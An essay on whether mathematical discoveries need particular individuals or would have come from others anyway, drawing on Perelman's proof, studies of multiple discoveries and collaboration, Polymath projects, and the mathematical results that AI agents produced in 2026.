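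The explanations of Perelman's proof run to about fifteen times as many pages as his own papers. By Thurston's standard, which judges a proof by whether it helps other people understand the subject, most of the work remained to be done in the summer of 2003. But many people could do that work, and three groups did it separately, whereas specialists had worked for twenty years without finding the entropy. A commenter on Aaronson's *Yau strikes back* (2006), a blog post about the dispute over credit, made much the same point in Perelman's favor, though he thought filling in the details had taken only months.

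Computers have now checked the proof too. In September 2026 two teams released formal proofs in Lean on the same day. One team included Bennett Chow, a Ricci flow specialist whose work Perelman had cited. Its proof, described in *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (Chow, 2026), follows the Hamilton–Perelman route. The other team, at Peking University, did most of its work in half a month with AI agents running on commercially available models. *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (FrenzyMath, 2026) reports that the result is about 3.2 million lines long and cost under $30,000. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Dong, 2026) describes how mathematicians prepared a blueprint with explicit milestones, so that agents could work in parallel and people could see where the agents were stuck.

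That is a tiny fraction of the time the human checkers took. But FrenzyMath mainly followed Morgan and Tian's book rather than Perelman's papers, so its agents started from a proof that people had already spent years expanding. Timing the same agents with only Perelman's 70 pages would be more informative.

### The quarrel over credit

Perelman had left so much unwritten that people could argue about who had completed the proof. Cao and Zhu originally titled their article "A complete proof of the Poincaré and geometrization conjectures." Their abstract, as a Physics Forums user copied it at the time, described their proof as "the crowning achievement" of the Hamilton–Perelman theory. Shing-Tung Yau, a Harvard mathematician and a close friend of Hamilton, had encouraged them to write the article. The New Yorker reported that Yau told an audience in Beijing that Hamilton deserved most of the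 credit, and that Perelman had only sketched many key ideas.

Kleiner and Lott complained in July 2006 that Cao and Zhu's article used their work without acknowledgment. Cao and Zhu apologized, published an erratum and issued a revised version with a new title that gave "full credit" for the Poincaré conjecture to Hamilton and Perelman. *Holes in the Argument* (Hond, 2006) describes the threat of a lawsuit over the New Yorker article's portrayal of Yau as seeking undeserved credit. The magazine stood by its reporting.

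Cao and Zhu contributed arguments of their own in place of some of Perelman's steps, and they were right that he had omitted details. Kleiner and Lott could say the same, but they never claimed the theorem. As with Newton's calculus, the delay before a full explanation appeared left room for a fight over credit, although Perelman had published everything essential and nobody seriously disputed his priority.

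### The refused prizes

In August 2006 the International Mathematical Union awarded Perelman a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and he declined it. Mètode quotes him as saying the medal was "completely irrelevant to me" because a correct proof needs no other recognition. He also complained that most mathematicians, though more or less honest themselves, tolerated those who weren't, and that people like him ended up isolated. He had resigned from the Steklov Institute in 2005.

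The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof of the conjecture. According to Science News' *Million-dollar math prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted*, the prize rules required publication in a refereed journal and a two-year wait, but Perelman had never submitted his papers to a journal. The institute awarded him the prize anyway in March 2010, after other people had published the details. He turned it down in July. CBS News quotes his main reason as "my disagreement with the organized mathematical community." He considered the community's decisions unjust, according to The Moscow Times' *Perelman Rejects $1M Prize*, and said Hamilton had contributed no less to the proof than he had.

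Perelman had nothing to gain by rating the twenty years of preparation as highly as his own contribution, and he knew better than almost anyone which steps had been hard. Still, this was one man's judgment, made while he was criticizing how mathematicians assign credit. Hamilton had published no way past the collapse problem in the seven years before Perelman's first paper, so an individualist can reply that the program might have stayed stuck for much longer. But the individualist would still have to explain why Perelman valued the earlier work so highly.

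## Would someone else have found it?

Without Perelman, Hamilton's program might have stayed stuck for decades, or another specialist might have found the entropy within a few years. Nobody can rerun history to check, so the best substitute is to look for multiples, which are discoveries that two or more people made independently. Leibniz worked out calculus on his own, so Europe would have had it without Newton. If most discoveries are multiples, hardly any discoverer was indispensable.

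### The list of 1922 and Merton's theory

In 1922 the Columbia University sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. According to Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. In the examples he quotes, five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad. "Given the railroad and electric motors," Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

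Around 1830, János Bolyai in Hungary and Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia each published a geometry that breaks Euclid's rule about parallels by allowing many lines through a point that never meet a given line. Carl Friedrich Gauss then told Bolyai's father, an old friend, that he had reached much the same results years earlier but had not published them. Lobachevsky's teacher had also taught the young Gauss, and some historians have suspected that hints of Gauss's work reached Bolyai and Lobachevsky through these two men, though nobody has proved it.

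The prime number theorem is a cleaner case. It states that the number of primes up to a large number x is about x/log x. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved it separately in 1896, both by showing that the zeta function has no zeros with real part 1. If one of them had not worked on it, the other would still have proved it in 1896. But both were following a plan from Bernhard Riemann's 1859 paper, so their double discovery is not evidence that anyone could have replaced Riemann.

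Merton took the argument furthest in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961). *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that singletons are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", and that all discoveries are in principle multiples. He still thought geniuses were exceptional. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a genius as the equivalent of "a considerable array of other scientists." On this view, if Gauss had died young, others would eventually have found each of his results, but it would have taken many people to find them all. Merton's evidence was that great scientists were involved in many multiples.

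Merton was more careful about inevitability than people who cite him tend to be. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. If funders avoid "wasteful" duplication by paying only one group to work on a problem, a solution that had looked inevitable may never come.

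### Multiples by chance

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that multiples can be common even when discovery is largely a matter of luck. Suppose 100 mathematicians work separately on a problem and each has a 1% chance of solving it. On average, one will succeed. The chance that all fail is 0.99^100, or 37%. The chance of exactly one success is also 37%, of two 18%, and of more than two 8%.

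When many people each have a small chance, the results depend almost entirely on the average number of successes, μ. The chance of exactly k successes is then close to

e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

which is the Poisson distribution. The table compares an average of one success with an average of five.

| Times somebody makes the discovery | Average of 1 | Average of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 0.7% |
| Once | 37% | 3.4% |
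| Twice | 18% | 8.4% |
| Three times or more | 8% | 87.5% |

In a Poisson model where each possible discovery is made once on average, about 632 out of 1,000 are made, and 264 of these are made more than once. A historian would find that 42% of known discoveries were multiples and might decide that discoveries are inevitable. But the historical record leaves out the 368 that were never made.

If discoveries were close to inevitable, as in the right-hand column, most multiples would involve three or more people, and discoveries made exactly twice would be fairly rare. With an average of one discoverer per discovery, pairs are three times as common as triples. Simonton reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He estimated that more than a third of the discoveries open to people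 are never made. In another study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained the pattern best and the "spirit of the times" came second. He thought luck played so large a part that the great-genius theory was no more tenable than the theory of inevitability.

The estimate for missed discoveries is much less reliable than the rest. Nobody can count them, so Simonton inferred their number from the pattern of pairs and triples. He later simulated several versions of the model, including some in which news of successes and failures spread. They all produced the same pattern of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes.

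### Two objections to the lists

One objection is that the lists merge different results. Five men who built steamboats did not necessarily build the same thing, and "the steamboat" is a single entry only because the description is so loose. Theorems are easier to compare, but the problem still arises, as it did with the fluid equations in 2026.

The other objection is that a list of multiples leaves out the discoveries made only once. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such lists show only that people can make the same discovery twice, and he gathers studies that try to measure how often they do. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, including mathematicians, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where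 researchers deposit nearly every finished protein structure in one database, the figure is 2.9%.

If an abandoned discovery had a 2 or 3% chance each year of being found by someone else, it would more likely than not still be missing 20 years later. But Clancy thinks the chance may be higher for important ideas. If it were 10% a year, an idea would have only a 12% chance of still being missing after 20 years. Evidence from biology supports him, since papers on proteins that several teams had solved averaged 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest.

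This goes against the individualist's suspicion that the singletons are the great discoveries, at least for discoveries whose importance people can see in advance. Clancy expects the irreplaceable ideas to be those whose importance becomes clear only afterward. Nobody was looking for Thurston's eight geometries, for example, whereas every topologist knew that the Poincaré conjecture mattered.

The Cold War came close to an experiment on this question, because it kept American and Soviet mathematicians apart for decades. Both countries had able mathematicians who learned from much the same textbooks, but they did not make the same discoveries. Clancy cites a study by Borjas and Doran (2012), who describe subjects that flourished around Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold in Moscow but had comparatively few followers in the United States. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi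 Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that mathematicians there had done a great deal of work on such problems.

### Blowup in the fluid equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. The main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as a propeller. Without the viscosity term, they are the Euler equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for deciding whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Its official statement accepts a proof that this never happens when no force acts, or an example in which it does happen, and the example may include a force as long as the force is smooth.

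Anyone can write down a velocity that blows up and define the force f as whatever balances the equation. Normally f then blows up too. The difficulty is making the enormous terms cancel so exactly that the force left over stays smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had been working on this for years. Most of the field used computers to look for blowups, as Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had done in 2013, but Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that didn't use computers in his 2021 dissertation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how he and Córdoba stack infinitely many layers, each a solution that doesn't blow up by itself, so that the combination does. In *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* (2023), they did this for the Euler equations. With Fan Zheng, they extended it to equations with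 weakened viscosity in *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations* (2024). Each layer's force was smooth, but the total force was too rough for the prize.

Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this program in their own time, using several companies' AI models. On August 15, 2026, after a slow year, they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had checked it in Lean.

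On September 1, OpenAI heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that these rumors, along with the strength of a new internal model, led the company to try the model on every open prize problem. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Some groups tried to prove smoothness and others to disprove it, and staff used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had found a Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force, which meets the terms of the prize. Formalizing it in Lean took 17 more hours. OpenAI published on September 8, about twelve hours after Buckmaster announced the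 Euler result.

*A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (November 2026) gives such a solution in which the force can be as small as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start. In its main example, the force also fades faster than any power of the distance to the point of blowup, so the fluid's own motion drives the blowup almost entirely there.

Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Two teams finished their plan, as two mathematicians finished Riemann's in 1896, but that does not show that anyone else would have come up with either plan. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the work themselves.

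The two efforts were not fully independent either. OpenAI states that its researchers and agents saw none of the rivals' work before publication. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Even if nothing leaked, OpenAI knew from the rumor that somebody had probably solved a problem of this kind. A commenter on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued that OpenAI picked this problem because it had heard that people were close to solving it, and that it was important that those people already had an approach.

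The theorems differed too. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the Euler blowup with a force, OpenAI proved it without one, and only OpenAI had a theorem about the full Navier–Stokes equations. In a list like Ogburn and Thomas's, all this would probably be one entry.

The September theorem left open whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on November 20 that Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had proved that it can. This result is stronger, because zero force counts as a smooth force. They computed an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls this method one of the expected paths.

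This is better evidence for inevitability than the September race. Before either team had announced anything, Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* described many theorists using machines to hunt for a blowup, so someone else in the field would probably have found the answer. By November, though, everybody knew that a blowup with a force existed, so looking for one without a force was less risky.

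### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition involves three variables, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had reduced this to roughly 1.31ⁿ, which is still exponential. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero, so none can avoid exponential growth. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on this hypothesis.

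OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on October 26, 2026, with a Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, so no value of c can work.

This is much closer to a true multiple discovery than Navier–Stokes. Both companies refuted the same precise statement, and Claude had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published. The dates don't rule out another rumor, but a rumor would not have contained the algorithm.

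It is also a discovery that people had failed to make. Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So people could understand the idea, and belief in the hypothesis may have kept them from looking for it.

### How independent were the AI systems?

Simonton's calculation assumes that each searcher succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful for two AI systems that learned from much the same papers. Suppose each system can solve half the problems it tries. If their successes are independent, both solve 25% of the problems, exactly one solves 50%, and neither solves the remaining 25%. If they always succeed on the same problems, both solve 50% and neither solves the other 50%. Every discovery is then a multiple, but more problems go unsolved. So the double refutation of October is good evidence that the result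 was within reach of the strongest systems of 2026, but weak evidence that mathematicians would have found it soon without them.

Better records would help settle how much of this was inevitable. A laboratory could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finished proof to fix its date without revealing its contents, so that a later rival could show it had not copied. Laboratories could also list the problems their systems failed to solve and how long they tried, information Merton lacked. OpenAI's September effort provides only a partial record, because the company took agents off the other prize problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

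Somebody could test whether Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were indispensable by training a model only on mathematics written before 2021, giving it the Navier–Stokes problem many times and seeing whether it ever comes up with the layers. If it did, that would suggest others would have reached their idea. If it kept failing while an otherwise identical model also trained on their papers succeeded, the individualist would have a strong case that those two people were indispensable, whoever finished the proof.

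## What teams, numbers and open communication add

The two accounts differ on how much adding people helps, especially on the hardest problems. There are good records of who published with whom, though nobody systematically records who had which idea. Economists have studied what happened when mathematicians suddenly moved between countries for political reasons. In a few projects, mathematicians held nearly all their discussions in public, so anyone can read how they reached the answer.

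### More mathematicians publish together

Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, studied 19.9 million papers from five decades and found that research had shifted toward teams in nearly every field. They were surprised that this included mathematics, "long thought the domain of the loner scientist" (quoted in Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*). The share of mathematical papers by two or more people rose from 19% to 57%, and the average number of authors from 1.22 to 1.84. The teams were still tiny, since the papers with more than one author must have averaged about 2.5. Expensive equipment can't be the whole explanation for the shift, because the social sciences changed in the same way, with team papers rising from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000.

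The trend has continued in at least one very abstract field, category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. The average paper in the field had 1.20 authors in 1960 and 1.96 in 2024, according to *Mapping Category Theory* (2026), but about a quarter of its researchers have never had a co-author.

In 2005 Jerrold Grossman surveyed everyone in MathSciNet, the database of the American Mathematical Society. *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics* (Agustín-Aquino, 2026) partly updated the survey with a random sample of 401 authors. They had an average of 8.54 co-authors over their careers, compared with 2.94 in Grossman's data, though the median was only 3. The Erdős number measures how closely a mathematician is connected through co-authorship to Paul Erdős, who wrote papers with hundreds of people. His co-authors have the number 1, their other co-authors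 have 2, and so on. The median Erdős number has fallen from 5 to 4. The sample mixes young authors with people at the end of long careers, and its most common specialties are operations research, statistics and computer science, so these figures may not describe pure mathematics well.

Papers by teams also attract more citations than papers by individuals. Wuchty and colleagues found that this advantage had grown over time and had come to include the most-cited papers. It holds even without self-citations. But that doesn't show that a second author makes a paper better, because strong mathematicians may attract more co-authors, and two people can give more talks about a paper than one.

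Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) used a different measure, which counts a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. The Scientist reported that they applied it to 42 million papers, 5 million patents and 16 million software products, and that small groups tended to produce the most disruptive work. Since nearly every team in mathematics is small, we can't learn much from this finding about whether a mathematician does better alone or with one partner.

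### Is there too much to learn?

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argued that teams grow because knowledge does. Each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so people train for longer, master a narrower area and rely on partners for the rest. Jones showed that Nobel laureates now make their great discoveries at a later age, and that inventors switch fields less often. But cheaper travel and communication would also produce larger teams. Author counts would also rise if people who were once only thanked in the acknowledgments now appear as authors, in which case collaboration may have increased less than the counts suggest.

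The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed Agrawal and colleagues to test Jones's idea, because Soviet research that had been hard to get suddenly became available. The Soviets had been very strong in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, and weak in others. If new knowledge makes people team up, authors elsewhere should have collaborated more in the subfields where the Soviets were strong. Agrawal and colleagues used papers in theoretical mathematics from 1970 to 2010 and left out any with Soviet authors.

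| Subfields | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviets strong | 1.34 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| Soviets weak | 1.26 | 1.55 | 0.29 |

After controlling for other differences, team size rose 8% more in subfields where the Soviets had been strong. Authors in those subfields also became more specialized. The same pattern appeared in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, so competition for jobs probably doesn't explain it. The journal version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), again found the effect outside the United States.

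This is good evidence that a burden of knowledge exists, though it seems fairly light. Teams grew by 0.29 authors even in subfields where little Soviet work arrived. If teams in the other subfields would have grown by the same amount anyway, the Soviet shock accounts for only about a third of their increase. The rest could come from the ordinary growth of knowledge, or from e-mail.

### More mathematicians, but no more mathematics

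Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, report that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, 336 of them to the United States. They were unusually productive, with a median of 13 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 5 for those who stayed. Borjas and Doran measured how closely the fields of 29,392 American mathematicians matched those of the Soviets, then compared how the Americans' output changed after 1992.

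Americans who worked on the same subjects as the Soviet émigrés published less. The estimates imply that an American whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly would have lost about 2.2 papers over 17 years, a period in which the average American published 6.8. Few Americans came close to a perfect match. The quarter whose fields matched the Soviets' most closely also wrote roughly a fifth fewer papers in the most-cited tenth. Those who coauthored with an émigré avoided this loss, but the number of highly cited papers they wrote didn't rise.

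Borjas and Doran predicted from the Americans' earlier careers that the Americans would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans and the émigrés together published 9,245 a year. From 1992 to 2008, their combined output was 284 papers a year above the prediction, a difference small enough to be chance.

This seems to count against the idea that more people produce more mathematics, but universities had hardly any more jobs to offer. American departments that grant doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Émigrés often took posts that would otherwise have gone to someone else, and young Americans in the affected fields were especially likely to stop publishing. Paper counts also don't measure the kind of help Diaconis got with his 20-year-old problem. Still, a communalist might have expected contact with one of the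 world's great mathematical schools to improve the best work of the Americans closest to it, and the citations show no sign of that.

Borjas and Doran also studied the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union while nearly a tenth of the workforce left (*Which Peers Matter?*, 2015). People don't emigrate at random, so Borjas and Doran compared mathematicians who had many Jewish peers with those who had few, because anti-Semitism gave Jewish mathematicians stronger reasons to leave.

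| Who left | What happened to those who stayed |
|---|---|
| People working on the same topics | About 7% more papers a year for each 10 percentage points who left |
| Colleagues in the same department | No consistent effect |
| Co-authors | No consistent effect on average, but the 5% who had the best co-authors wrote 8% fewer papers for each 10% of them who left |

Fabian Waldinger found something similar in Germany, where leading scientists left during the Nazi era. According to Borjas and Doran's summary of his 2010 and 2012 papers, doctoral students who lost their supervisors did worse afterward, but professors who lost colleagues in the same department published as much as before. So working directly with an outstanding person seems to matter a good deal, and merely being in the same department much less than people assume. That fits Thurston's belief that mathematicians pass on ways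 of thinking by talking, but only if the talking is part of supervision or joint work.

### A few people write most of the papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of authors with n papers falls in proportion to 1/n². Suppose that 1,000 people have written exactly one paper each. Lotka's law then gives 250 people with two papers, 111 with three and 10 with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers and everyone publishes alone, there are about 1,635 authors and 5,187 papers in total. The 95 authors with ten or more papers make up 6% of all authors and wrote 45% of the papers.

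Mathematics departs from Lotka's law at the bottom, where it predicts that 61% of authors have only one paper. In Agustín-Aquino's sample the figure is 32%, down from 43% in Grossman's survey. But output is at least as concentrated at the top. The average author in the sample has 12.47 papers, and nine-tenths of authors have 29 or fewer. Agustín-Aquino also gives the cut-offs between the other tenths, which put a ceiling on how much each group can have written. Added together, these ceilings show that the bottom nine-tenths account for at most 48% of the total, so the top tenth must account for at least 52%. (A joint paper counts once for each author here.)

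An individualist would expect this gap, and it is much too large for differences in hours worked to explain. But the gap isn't proof of a difference in ability, because recognition can itself make people more productive, as Thurston thought.

The Soviet émigrés are a partial test of whether high output depends on the person, because they had to start again in another country. Between 1992 and 2008 the median émigré in the United States published 21 papers, while the median American in the study published one. Highly productive mathematicians therefore seem to stay productive when they move. The comparison favors the émigrés, though, because many of the Americans had already stopped publishing and elite universities hired many of the newcomers.

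### Prime gaps, alone and in a crowd

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a research problem together in public. He called the experiment Polymath. Its first project took six weeks to outline a new proof of a theorem about patterns that must appear when one shades enough cells of a grid. *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014) gathers the recollections of participants in the eighth project, which started from a theorem that one man had proved alone.

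The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Until 2013, nobody had proved this for any fixed gap, however large, without assuming another conjecture. Then Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000. He adapted methods from several earlier mathematicians and combined them himself.

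Zhang's proof uses patterns such as (0, 2, 6), which stands for the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6. When n is 5, these are the primes 5, 7 and 11. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is useless because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. A pattern is admissible if no prime always divides one of its numbers. Zhang showed that for any admissible pattern with 3,500,000 entries, there are infinitely many n for which at least two of the resulting numbers are prime. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the pattern, and he had a suitable pattern less than 70,000,000 wide.

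Other people could try to lower this number in several ways. They could use computers to search for narrower patterns of the same length. They could also make shorter patterns sufficient, either by improving Zhang's estimates of how evenly the primes are spread or by using those estimates more efficiently. People working on one part needed only a number or a formula from the other parts. Tao, who led the project, described it as a production line, and for several weeks the project lowered the bound nearly every day.

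| Date | Who | Largest gap needed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 70,000,000 | First fixed bound |
| End of May 2013 | Mark Lewko, Tim Trudgian, Scott Morrison | 59,470,640 | Small savings in the pattern |
| Summer 2013 | Polymath8, first phase | 4,680 | Pattern length down from 3,500,000 to 632 |
| Fall 2013 | James Maynard | 600 | A better sieve |
| Spring 2014 | Polymath8 with Maynard | 246 | Maynard's method, pushed further |

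Some of this progress depended on the project being open. Andrew Sutherland, who found narrow patterns by computer, was not an expert in this kind of number theory. Philippe Michel thought he and three colleagues would probably have forgotten their improvement to Zhang's estimates if there had been no Polymath to give it to. When the group solved an optimization problem, somebody soon pointed out that the answer was already in the literature. But only a dozen or two people were active, and Emmanuel Kowalski felt the project was close to an ordinary collaboration that anybody could join.

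Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, stayed out of the first phase to avoid competing with it. He went back to an idea he had tried some months before about the sieve, the part of the argument that gives extra weight to those n for which the pattern is likely to contain primes. This time he got past the difficulty and reached a bound of 600 without the estimates that were the hardest part of Zhang's proof, and on which Polymath had spent months. The group was proofreading its own paper, then 163 pages long, when he announced his result.

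Maynard joined the second phase, in which better computation and further changes to the sieve lowered the bound to 246. The group also showed that if a strong conjecture about the distribution of primes is true, the bound falls to 6, the width of the pattern (0, 2, 6), though sieves alone cannot lower it further.

Zhang and Maynard each made their main step alone, and the crowd then worked out how much their results could be improved. This supports the view that individuals take the decisive steps, but it doesn't show that Zhang or Maynard was irreplaceable. Tao independently reached much the same idea as Maynard, and Green (2014), in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, credits the simpler proof to both. Tao had by then spent months immersed in the project, so his version probably owes something to the crowd.

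### Twenty-two million small problems

Polymath relied on people to check everything. Kowalski read the first paper line by line, recalculated every constant and found only one minor mistake. The referees found a few more. He thought a paper this long could have serious errors if a loose group wrote it without somebody like Tao to guide them. Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that Tao came to see this checking as the bottleneck and wanted computers to do it.

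Tao tried this in November 2023 on a proof that he, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners had just finished. He divided the proof into pieces of about five lines and posted lists of them, and volunteers claimed pieces and wrote them in Lean. The job took about three weeks. Lean checked the work, so nobody had to trust a stranger's.

In September 2024 Tao started the Equational Theories Project, this time with questions that nobody had answered. It concerned laws about an operation ∘ that combines two things into one, as addition does. One law is x ∘ y = y ∘ x, which says that order doesn't matter. Another is x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z, which says that grouping doesn't matter. The first doesn't imply the second. For example, if x ∘ y is the average of x and y, order doesn't matter but grouping does, because averaging 0 with 0 and then with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0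 and 4 gives 1.

There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, so there are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions about whether one law implies another. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe how more than fifty contributors answered all of them, with Lean checking the proofs. About 37% of the implications are true. Many answers follow from others (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C), so the group had to prove only 10,657 implications directly and refute 586,925. A single counterexample, such as the average, can refute many implications at once.

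Hartnett describes how the work slowed down. Simple computer searches settled more than 99% of the questions within days. There were 238 left after a month, about 30 at the New Year, and four at the end of March. The project finished on 14 April 2025. Perhaps two dozen refutations needed special constructions. Several people contributed to the hardest, which took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. In a variant that allows only finite sets, one question and its mirror image were still open when the paper came out in December 2025.

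The mathematician John Baez said early on that the project "seems like a colossal waste of time". Most of the 22 million answers probably don't matter much to anybody. But the difficult cases led the group to "magma cohomology", a version of a standard algebraic tool for these very general operations. When Tao asked Baez, an expert on cohomology, about it, Baez said he had never come across it.

### What divides and what doesn't

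Suppose a proof needs 100 separate lemmas and each would take one person a week. A hundred people could finish in a week instead of two years. But if one lemma takes a year, the proof takes a year, however many people join. The Equational Theories Project went much like this. Nearly everything took a few days, and the rest took more than six months.

Sutherland thought Polymath8 had worked because it had a famous problem, a number that measured progress, parts that people could improve separately and a very good leader. Several other Polymath projects started with just as much enthusiasm and stalled when the first ideas ran out. One of these, on the "hot spots" conjecture, produced some ideas that were later useful in a separate paper. Translating a proof into Lean is especially easy to divide, because the author can state every piece in advance. Before Perelman found the entropy, nobody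 could have divided Hamilton's problem with collapsing spaces this way, because nobody knew what the pieces were.

Even when a step can't be divided, many people can work on it by each trying a different idea. This raises the chance that one of them succeeds, but the more people there are, the more they repeat each other's work (economists measure this with a duplication exponent).

A group clearly speeds up checking, calculating, improving a bound and searching the literature. Finding a new approach still looks mostly like the work of one or two people, even when a crowd is working on the same problem. I put less weight on the second conclusion because it rests on a few famous cases.

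Co-author counts can't show whether an idea came from one person or several, because the authors of a two-person paper may have found the idea together, or one may have had it and the other helped to write it up. The Soviet studies mix the effect of new ideas with the effect of a shortage of jobs. Nobody knows how well the open projects would have gone without Tao. After the three-week Lean project, Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib initiative, pointed out that it got so much help because it was high-profile. The Polymath blogs could provide better evidence, since they are public and dated. Somebody could trace each fall in the prime-gap bound back to the comments that led to it, and count how often the idea came from one person and how often from several.

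## How AI systems produced new mathematics in 2026

AI systems leave a fuller record than human groups of how they reach their ideas, because they do much of their reasoning in writing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published parts of that reasoning. Readers can often see how many agents worked on a proof and what people told them, though a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what led it to an idea. The Navier–Stokes blowup result took about 10,000 agents, but most of the year's published results took only one agent each.

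### One agent and the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbors and each pair is shared by two points. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance that occurs in many directions and shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Swapping the numbers in each sum and changing their signs gives 16 grid points at distance √65 from any given point.

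| Squared distance | As a sum of two squares | Neighbors of each point | Pairs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0² + 1² | 4 | 2n |
| 5 | 1² + 2² | 8 | 4n |
| 65 = 5 × 13 | 1² + 8², 4² + 7² | 16 | 8n |
| 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 | 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31², 23² + 24² | 32 | 16n |

Each new prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of neighbors. It also makes the distance longer, so the grid needs many more points before most of them have all their neighbors. The number of pairs therefore grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, but more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power of n above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could reach such a power.

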